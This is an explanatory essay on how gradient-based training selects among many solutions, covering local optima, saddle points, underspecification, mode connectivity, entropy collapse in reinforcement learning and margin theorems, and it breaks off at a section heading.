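# Local optima and the robustness of solutions found by gradient-based training

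## Gradient-based training and what it means for a solution to be robust

Gradient-based training is the standard method for setting a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a collection of examples. The final weights are the solution. Networks trained this way often do very well on inputs that resemble the training examples but badly on inputs that are unusual or that somebody has altered to cause a failure. A common explanation is that training got stuck in a "local optimum", a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists further away. Whether this explanation is right depends on the meaning of "local optimum", which is narrower in mathematics than in conversation.

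### The loss and the gradient step

The loss, written L(w), is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights w does on the training data. A common choice is squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between output and target across the training examples. A loss of zero means a perfect fit. The loss landscape is the surface we get by treating each possible setting of the weights as a point on a map and the loss there as the height of the ground.

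The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Taken together these slopes point in the steepest direction uphill, so training moves the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Computing the exact gradient over millions of examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data drawn anew at each step. The estimate is right on average but noisy at any one step. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, follow different paths.

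Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point may be a local minimum, where no small change in the weights lowers the loss, or a global minimum, where no change of any size does. It may also be a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A network with two weights in sequence has one. Suppose it multiplies its input by u and the result by v, and both the input and the target are 1. The loss is (uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. A small increase in both weights lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it. Gradient descent started at this point would stay there, but after almost any small nudge it would reach a loss of zero.

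Some losses are convex, meaning roughly that their landscape is a single bowl or trough. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will find it. Neural network losses are not convex, so this guarantee does not hold. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trace the resulting worry about bad local minima from Minsky and Papert's critique of early networks through the 1990s and 2000s, and judge that experience with large networks has shown it to be misplaced. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) is more cautious, reporting that gradient methods appear to bring real networks close to the global minimum, but that the favoured explanation, that the networks have more weights than data, is still largely conjecture.

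### Why many solutions fit the same data

Having more weights than data also means that infinitely many settings of the weights usually fit the data exactly, if any do. This second consequence matters more for robustness. It arises because each training example imposes one equation on the weights, requiring the output for that input to equal its target, and a system with more unknowns than equations usually has infinitely many solutions if it has any, as x + y = 1 does.

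*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) calculates the dimension of the set of weights with zero loss. It considers a network with n weights, a single output and smooth internal functions, trained on d examples, where n is larger than d. Fitting one example exactly restricts the weights to a surface of dimension n − 1, and d such surfaces normally intersect in a set of dimension n − d. The weights with zero loss, if any exist, therefore form a smooth set of dimension n − d, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. Cooper also showed that such weights exist when the last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. At a typical point of the set, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss) has d positive eigenvalues and n − d equal to zero, so the loss is flat to a first approximation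 along n − d independent directions. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem for networks with q outputs and N examples, in which the dimension is the number of weights minus qN.

Real networks have a lot of this slack. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which are sorted into ten classes. Ten outputs for each photograph make 500,000 equations, which would leave more than 1.1 million spare dimensions. This count is only a rough guide, because the theorems assume smooth functions and this network contains functions with a corner. The network fitted every training label and classified about 89% of unseen photographs correctly. They then replaced the labels with random ones.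 The same architecture again fitted all 50,000, but its accuracy on unseen photographs fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

A network this flexible should also have weights that label every training photograph correctly but label unseen ones at random, a construction Zhang and colleagues mention for linear models. A perfect fit therefore cannot explain good performance on new photographs. Solutions that fit all the training data are called interpolating solutions, and some of the explanation must lie in which of them the training procedure tends to reach. Researchers call this tendency the procedure's implicit bias.

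### Accuracy, robustness and other wanted properties

Most benchmark scores measure accuracy on held-out inputs of the same kind as the training data. Developers shuffle their data, set part of it aside, train on the rest, and count the model's correct answers on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts share any peculiarities of the dataset.

A toy experiment by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shows how little such a score can reveal. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy dropped to chance because it had been using location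 and ignoring shape. A network that used location, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed the ordinary test, and nothing in the training data indicated that the experimenters wanted it to use shape.

Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers when inputs change in some stated way. One of the two most studied kinds of change is distribution shift, where the inputs met in use come from a different source than the training inputs, such as another hospital, camera or year. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital very well, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in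 Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a drop in accuracy of more than 20% for BERT-base, an early language model, on shifted tests of language understanding.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network err. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) separates these small perturbations from the larger changes of distribution shift. Robustness to adversarial examples can be measured by the robust radius, which is the size of the smallest change to an input that flips the network's answer. Robust accuracy follows from this and is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that distribution shift has no such formula, because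 nobody can list in advance all the ways the world may differ from the training data. A large robust radius gives some protection against random noise, but it does not necessarily help when the data comes from a new hospital.

Developers also want properties besides accuracy and robustness. Examples from Pascanu and colleagues include keeping old skills while a network is trained on new ones. For chatbots, an important one is refusing harmful requests. A chatbot that answers a plainly worded request for a poison recipe lacks this property. One that refuses the plain request but complies when it is disguised has the property, but not robustly.

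### Three causes of a disappointing solution

When a trained network falls short in one of these ways, some other setting of the same weights may behave as its developers wanted. If no such setting exists, the network is too small or has the wrong design, and no training could help. If one does exist, the question is how its training loss compares with that of the solution found.

If the wanted solution has a clearly lower loss than the one training found, the problem lies in the search. Training got stuck at a poor local minimum or near a saddle point, or it ended too soon. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, call the resulting gap optimisation error. A better search method would remove it.

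If the two losses are equal, the search has succeeded and the problem is which solution it selected. The data don't favour either solution, so incidental factors such as the starting weights, the learning rate or the scale of the inputs determine which one training finds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

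If the solution developers want has a higher loss than the one training finds, the objective is at fault, and more thorough optimisation will lead away from what they want. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so the most accurate predictor on that data had to use the ink. A language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text has the same problem. Where the text contains harmful instructions, a model that declined to continue them would predict the text less accurately.

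In practice, researchers rarely have the desired solution to compare against. D'Amour and colleagues suggest comparing the defects of identically trained networks instead. A structural failure should produce the same defect in every network, whereas underspecification should make the defects vary between runs. This test is imperfect because a strong implicit bias can lead every run to the same solution even when others score equally well.

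People use "local optimum" loosely for all three situations. Strictly, the term applies only when the search is stuck, and not if it is stuck at a saddle point.

### A worked example with two inputs

The smallest case of a fragile selection needs two weights and one training example. Let a model compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose x₁ registers the outline of a cow and x₂, on a scale ten times as large, the grass around it. In the training data the two always agree: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10, and the target is 1, for "cow". The loss is

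L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + 10w₂ − 1)²

This loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. Its landscape is a straight trough whose floor is the line w₁ + 10w₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. Every point on that line also scores perfectly on held-out pictures of cows on grass.

The gradient is 2(w₁ + 10w₂ − 1) times the vector (1, 10). Every step therefore runs along the direction (1, 10), and a run that starts from zero keeps w₂ at exactly ten times w₁. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 202η. With η = 0.001 that factor is 0.798. The first step takes the weights to (0.002, 0.02) and the output to 0.202, and after twenty steps the output is within about 0.01 of the target. The limit is the point where the direction (1, 10) meets the floor of the trough:

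w = (1, 10)/101 ≈ (0.0099, 0.099)

The outline contributes 1/101 to the output, and the grass, x₂, contributes 100/101, or about 99%. If the cow is on a beach instead and x₂ changes from 10 to −10, the output becomes 1/101 − 100/101, or about −0.98. The solution (1, 0), which also has zero training loss, still outputs 1.

Lafon and Thomas prove more generally that, for a linear model with more weights than examples (and no redundant examples), gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. Their formula for it, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where X is the matrix of inputs and y the targets, gives (1, 10)/101 here. The preference for short weight vectors comes from the starting point and from the steps never moving along the floor of the trough, not from a term in the loss. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024)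 likewise observes that the choice of starting point alone can change the result. Starting at (1, −0.5) instead of zero, gradient descent in the example ends near (1.05, −0.005), which relies almost wholly on the outline and outputs about 1.1 on the beach.

The solution also depends on the units. If x₂ had been recorded on the same scale as x₁, the run from zero would have ended at (0.5, 0.5). Deep networks can favour one feature over another for other reasons, including a bias towards simple features, but in this example scale is the only reason. The solutions don't differ in curvature either. Zhang and colleagues note that, for linear models in general, the Hessian is the same at every solution; here its eigenvalues are 202 and 0 everywhere.

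Calling (1, 0) the robust solution needs qualification. The table compares three global minima under different changes to the input. Its last column gives the robust radius, which is the length of the smallest change to the input (1, 10) that brings the output to zero, taking the sign of the output as the answer.

| Weights | Training loss | Output if x₂ changes sign | Output if x₁ changes sign | Robust radius |
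|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10)/101 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 10.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 10 |

The solution that gradient descent finds is the most robust one against an adversary who can change both inputs by a limited total amount, because the shortest weight vector gives the largest radius. It fails on the beach because the change in x₂ has length 20, far outside that radius. There is reason to prefer the solution (1, 0) only if we know that the outline will keep its meaning and the grass will not, and the training data do not contain that information. A small norm does not guarantee accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues halved the test error of a minimum-norm model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 1.2% to 0.6% by preprocessing the images, although this raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

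After a small change to the data, the fragility comes from the objective rather than from which solution training selects. Suppose the outline detector misfires in one training picture out of ten, so that x₁ = −1 there while x₂ and the target stay the same. The solution (1, 0) now has an error of 2 on those pictures and an average loss of 0.4. The only setting with zero loss is (0, 0.1), which gives the outline no weight and outputs −1 for a cow on the beach. Gradient descent will reach this setting from any starting point, and so will any other method that minimises this loss.

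## Proofs and measurements on whether training gets stuck at high loss

### The old worry about bad local minima

Researchers once had good reason to expect training to get stuck. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably, which helped push the field towards methods with convex losses. There was also a theoretical reason. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. But that proof concerns the worst possible dataset, so it is weak evidence about training on photographs or text.

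The worry that training would get stuck at high loss weakened as networks grew. Choromanska and colleagues report that people training larger networks got nearly the same performance from different runs, even though the runs ended at different weights. The final training loss is more direct evidence of whether a network got stuck. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained ten networks of each of several designs on CIFAR-10. They measured cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives to the correct class, which is about 2.3 for an untrained network choosing among ten classes. Their 56-layer residual network (a deep design with connections that skip layers) ended at an average training loss of 0.0022. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so no other setting of the weights could have improved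 on this by more than 0.0022. Their smallest network, with a single convolutional layer, ended at 0.54, but it may have got stuck or may have been too small to do better.

### Saddle points and the coin-toss argument

One popular explanation for this success is based on the curvature at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, and a saddle point if the signs are mixed. If each sign were an independent coin toss, a network with 20 weights would have all positive eigenvalues at only about one in a million critical points (1 in 2²⁰). Modern networks have millions of weights, so almost every critical point would have a direction in which the loss decreases.

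Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, drew a more careful version of this argument from statistical physics. For certain random functions of many variables, the Hessian's eigenvalues at a critical point follow a semicircular distribution that shifts towards negative values as the error grows, so a larger share of directions curve downward. Critical points with error far above the global minimum therefore almost always have many downward directions, and local minima almost always have error close to that of the global minimum.

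Dauphin and colleagues tested whether networks behave like these random functions by training a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searching for critical points at various levels of error. The share of negative eigenvalues rose with the error, as it does for the random functions. However, the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle distribution, and a large group of them were near zero.

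Real Hessians depart from the coin-toss picture for a reason that we can write down. For a sum of squared errors, where f is the network's output on one example and r is its error there,

∇²L = 2 Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + 2 Σ r ∇²f

Only the second sum can produce negative eigenvalues, and it shrinks as the fit improves because its terms are multiplied by the errors. The signs of the eigenvalues therefore depend on each other and on the loss. At a perfect fit only the first sum is left, which is why Cooper's count gives one positive eigenvalue per training example and zeros for the remaining dimensions. For example, the Hessian of the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)² has eigenvalues 2 and −2 at the saddle point u = v = 0, and 4 and 0 at the solution u = v = 1.

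Saddle points can still slow training. If this network starts at u = v = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the weights by about 1.02. After about 230 steps the weights reach 0.1, but the loss has only fallen from 1.00 to 0.98. About 150 more steps bring it below 0.04. Someone who stopped the run at step 200 would probably conclude that it was stuck in a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues think such plateaus explain much of what people had blamed on local minima.

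### Proofs of good landscapes and their assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the random-function picture from the network itself. They studied networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from input to output, with the weights along each path multiplied together. Under a list of assumptions, this sum turns into the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with disordered spins:

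- The input on each path is an independent Gaussian number, although in a real network many paths share one input.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the input.
- A small set of distinct weights, spread almost evenly over the connections, can stand in for all the weights.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

For large networks of this idealised kind, the lowest critical points lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially with network size. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends up in the band, but acknowledged that some of the assumptions may be unrealistic. Kawaguchi raised the more damaging objection that the training targets do not appear in the resulting formula, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Baskerville,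 Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLU neurons, but they also describe the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work mostly no longer derives explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

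Choromanska and colleagues also argued that the global minimum is not worth finding because it often leads to overfitting. That argument now looks weak, because Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier that fit its training data perfectly and was still accurate on new images.

Kawaguchi's own theorem needs much milder assumptions but covers a simpler model, the deep linear network, which multiplies the input by a series of weight matrices with no non-linear function in between. The theorem assumes squared-error loss and no more outputs than inputs. Two matrices built from the training data must also have full rank (roughly, no redundancy), and a third must have distinct eigenvalues. Under these conditions, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle point, for any depth and any layer widths.

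Depth does make some of the saddle points worse. Each has at least one direction of negative curvature when the network has one hidden layer, but some have none when it has two or more. For example, a network of three weights in sequence with loss (uvw − 1)² has such a saddle point at u = v = w = 0. The first and second derivatives are all zero there, so they don't indicate which direction lowers the loss, even though a small increase in all three weights would lower it.

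A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, so the theorem does not cover the networks people use. Kawaguchi extended it to ReLU networks by assuming that each path switches on with the same probability, independently of the inputs and weights, and by averaging the output over this switching before computing the loss, which makes the network linear again. But ReLU networks are useful because different inputs activate different paths. The assumption removes this property, and Kawaguchi calls the independence unrealistic.

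Proofs for very wide networks keep the non-linearity. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, assumed squared error, smooth activation functions, random starting weights, a small learning rate and training inputs of which no two are parallel. To see how the argument goes, collect the errors on all the training examples in a vector r. When the loss is the sum of their squares, one small step changes them approximately by

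r ← (I − 2ηK) r

Each entry of the matrix K is the inner product of the output gradients for two training examples. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive, every component of the error shrinks at each step and converges to zero. (In the cow example, K is the single number 101, which gives the factor 1 − 202η.) K changes as the weights change, which complicates the argument, but in a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays close to its starting value throughout.

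For ordinary fully connected networks, the number of neurons the proof requires in each layer grows polynomially with the number of examples and exponentially with depth. Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call this amount of extra capacity unrealistic. The proof shows that training reaches zero loss, but not whether the solution it finds is robust.

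### Small networks that do get stuck

No theorem could rule out bad local minima for neural networks in general, because some networks have them. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies a problem that ought to be easy. A "target" network adds up the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. A second network of the same form, with n neurons, is trained to reproduce the target's output on Gaussian inputs. When n = k, the second network can solve the problem perfectly by copying the first. The loss is the exact average over all possible inputs, so a lack of data can't cause training to fail.

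They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes up to 20. With k = n = 6, it ended at a spurious local minimum (one that is not global) in 0.3% of runs, compared with 34.6% at 10 neurons and 94% at 20. To prove that these minima exist, they used exact arithmetic to confirm that the gradient at each end point was almost zero and that the curvature was positive in every direction. They then used a bound on the third derivatives to show that a true local minimum lies within about two millionths of each end point, with a loss clearly above zero.

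These minima are hard to reconcile with the coin-toss argument. A network of 20 neurons with 20 inputs each has 400 weights. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin toss, all 400 would be positive at about one in 10¹²⁰ critical points, but gradient descent found such points in most runs.

Extra neurons made training fail much less often. One extra neuron cut the failure rate from 34.6% to 0.1% for a target of 10 neurons, and from 93.4% to 49.1% for a target of 19. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima at any size they tried, though they did not prove that none exist. Their networks are tiny, have one layer of trained weights and learn from artificial data, so the percentages don't carry over to practical networks. The experiment does show that training can get stuck when a network has barely enough capacity for its task, which fits the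 early reputation of small networks for getting stuck.

### Searches that stop where there is no critical point

Frye and colleagues raised a different problem with the measurements behind the saddle-point picture. Methods for finding critical points, including the one Dauphin and colleagues used, use the Hessian to predict where the gradient will be zero. If the gradient points in a direction along which the Hessian is zero, the Hessian provides no usable prediction, and the method may stop even though the loss still slopes. Frye and colleagues call such points gradient-flat.

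Part of one of their examples can be shown with a single variable. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has its only critical point at x = −3. At x = √2, its second derivative is zero and its slope is about 3.3. The slope is gentler there than at nearby points, so a method that tries to reduce the slope can settle at √2 and never reach −3, whereas ordinary gradient descent would continue past √2.

Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches on a small network trained to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 ended at likely critical points, while 28 ended in gradient-flat regions and 58 in neither. When they plotted the share of downward directions against the loss for the most gradient-flat points of each search, the result closely resembled the published curves, although most of these points were not critical points. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small a gradient they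 required, so nobody can tell which kind of point they found.

This leaves the saddle-point account with much weaker experimental support than its popularity suggests. It is not evidence that training gets stuck, since gradient descent can still make progress where the loss surface slopes. Frye and colleagues say their results do not refute the idea that training avoids bad minima, but they did find one bad local minimum in a network with ample capacity trained on 50 randomly labelled images.

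### Paths between separately trained solutions

Other researchers have tested whether regions of high loss separate the solutions that training reaches. Solutions do seem to be separated along a straight line, since averaging the weights of two networks trained from different seeds usually gives a useless network. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that two trained VGG-16 networks each had an error rate of about 7% on CIFAR-10, while a network midway between them had an error rate of 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

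They then looked for a curve between the two trained networks along which the loss stays low. Their method holds the two networks fixed and connects them by a curve with one adjustable point, which is a full set of weights. At each step it picks a random position on the curve, computes the loss of the network at that position, and moves the adjustable point to lower that loss. After many steps, the loss is low along the whole curve if such a curve exists. The table gives the highest values they measured for the separately trained networks, along the straight line, and along the trained curve. The losses include a small penalty on the size of the weights.

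| Network and data | Loss: trained networks | Loss: straight line | Loss: curve | Test error: trained networks | Test error: straight line | Test error: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points along the straight line between two trained networks, moved each point downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more points wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. On CIFAR-10, their 20-layer residual networks had an average training loss of 0.016, and the highest point on the paths between them averaged 0.032. On some paths the loss rose by a larger factor, up to eight,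 but from very low starting values. Because the method may miss the best path, these figures are upper limits on the true barriers.

The barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper, and Draxler and colleagues explain why with a network of two hidden neurons, A and B. Swapping the two, along with their outgoing weights, gives a network that computes the same function from a different point in weight space. The network makes mistakes partway through a gradual move from one arrangement to the other, but a spare neuron C makes it possible to avoid them. C first takes over B's role, so B can change into a copy of A. B then takes over A's role, and A changes into a copy of the original B and replaces C. The output can stay the same throughout. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimated barriers statistically instead of searching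 for paths, and also found lower barriers in large networks than in small ones.

Swaps like this also account for some of the high loss on straight lines between solutions. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in 100! ways that all compute the same function, and nothing makes two training runs settle on the same order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the neurons of one trained network to match those of another before averaging the two. For sufficiently wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, this nearly eliminated the rise in loss along the straight line, called the barrier, but a barrier remained at ordinary widths. Runs that share their early training may not need any reordering. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a single network for a while, then made two copies and continued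 training them with different data orders. When they made the copies after an early phase of training, loss stayed low along the straight line between the two results.

The seemingly separate optima that different seeds produce are often parts of one connected low-loss region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks. At least for these networks, the solutions that training reaches are not isolated minima.

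Networks in the same connected region can still behave differently. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of images two deep networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one path and got a test error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% when they averaged only the two end networks. This could not happen if all the networks on the path made the same mistakes. A robust solution and a fragile one may therefore lie in the same connected region and have the same loss. Gradient descent could then move between them without crossing a barrier, but differences in loss would not drive it from one to the other.

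### Early settling in reinforcement learning

The results so far concern supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Because the system gets no feedback on actions it did not try, settling early on a mediocre solution is a real problem.

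Take a choice between two actions. The best one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0.8. The system holds a score, or logit, for each action, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of the logits. Let p be the probability of the best action. The expected reward is 0.8 + 0.2p, and its gradient with respect to the best action's logit is

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.8)

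If p = 0.001, this gradient is about 0.0002. A supervised learner with the same probabilities and cross-entropy loss would have a gradient of size 1 − p, or 0.999, on the same logit, 5,000 times as large. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the reinforcement learner needs about 2,500 steps to raise p from 0.001 to 0.5. Starting from 0.1, it needs about 34.

In practice the learner must estimate the gradient from the actions it tries, which makes the problem worse. The simplest method reinforces any action that earns a positive reward, so trying the second action, with its reward of 0.8, changes the best action's logit by −0.0008. Trying the best action changes it by +0.999, but the learner does this only once in a thousand tries. The average change is still +0.0002. A typical run therefore drifts away from the best action until it happens to try it, and the drift makes trying it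 less likely. Subtracting the average reward first reduces the drift, but a run of 100 tries will still miss the best action about 90% of the time.

The learner is on a plateau rather than at a local optimum. Expected reward rises with p everywhere, so exact gradient steps would eventually reach the best action, but that may take longer than anybody is willing to train.

### Entropy collapse and the pass@k dispute

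The same difficulty arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when the model always picks the same one. In the two-action example, entropy is 0.69 when the two actions are equally likely and 0.008 when p = 0.001.

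Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell steeply early in training unless they intervened, and that most of the improvement came in the same period. Across several model families, they fit performance R to entropy H with the curve R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and data. The curve predicts a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero, though it is a fitted relationship and not a law. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning the right answer, but it is harmful when the model stops trying approaches that would have turned out better.

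Part of the collapse comes from a limit that common training methods use to keep training stable. In one update, a token's probability can rise to at most a fixed multiple of its old value, typically 1.2. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPO* that a token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. They loosened the upper limit and reported that entropy stayed higher.

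Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. Their disagreement centers on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, a model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training, then solve A in 95% of attempts and B in none afterward. Its average pass@1 would rise from 16% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 would fall from over 99% to 50%.

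In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had not added new ones.

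One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large k. Their result depends on another language model's judgment of the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning among the starting model's answers to most of them, so guessing probably does not explain the whole effect.

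Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, with measures to preserve entropy. It solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and pass@k at high k still fell on some mathematics tests. Narrowing therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model and which tasks they choose. When it occurs, it can be a failure of search in the strict sense. In the example with problems A and B, a model that solved both would earn more reward than the trained model does, but a model that never solves B gets no reward for B to learn from.

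## Proofs that gradient descent can choose a fragile solution when a robust one exists

When training fits the data, robustness depends on which of the many solutions it reaches. In the cow example, gradient descent from zero ended at the shortest weight vector with zero loss. Several groups have used a related rule, which holds for a large family of neural-network classifiers, to prove that training can end at a fragile network even though a robust one fits the same data.

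### The margin theorem

Suppose each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the network answers with the sign of its output f(xᵢ). The product yᵢf(xᵢ) is then positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. The exponential loss is the average of e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the n training examples. The logistic loss averages ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) instead, which is almost the same when yᵢf(xᵢ) is large and positive. Neither loss can reach zero, and a network that already classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by making all its outputs larger, so its weights keep growing and never converge.

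However, the direction of the weights can settle. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, including bias terms, which are constants that neurons add to their inputs. A network is homogeneous if multiplying θ by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Two-layer ReLU networks have this property with power 2, so doubling all the weights makes the output four times as large. Scaling θ this way never changes the sign of the output, so the network's answers depend only on the direction of θ.

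Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out which directions training can converge to. They studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate their theorem, which starts from a moment when the average loss is below 1/n. With the exponential loss, this can happen only if every answer is correct, because a single mistake would contribute at least 1/n. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the following problem:

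minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and yᵢf(xᵢ) is the margin of example i. Any homogeneous network that classifies the training data correctly can meet the constraints if its weights are scaled up enough. The goal is to find the network that meets them with the smallest ‖θ‖. This is equivalent to finding the largest margin at a fixed ‖θ‖, so it is called the maximum-margin problem.

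The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the counterpart, for problems with constraints, of the condition that the gradient is zero. In this problem they require that the constraints hold and that

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights and λᵢ is zero for any example whose margin is above 1. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients from the examples that only just meet their constraint.

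The shape of the loss explains why training tends towards such a state. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)). If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first pulls about 7 times as hard as the second. Once the weights have grown enough to double the margins to 20 and 24, the first pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any noticeable influence.

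### A local optimum in the exact sense

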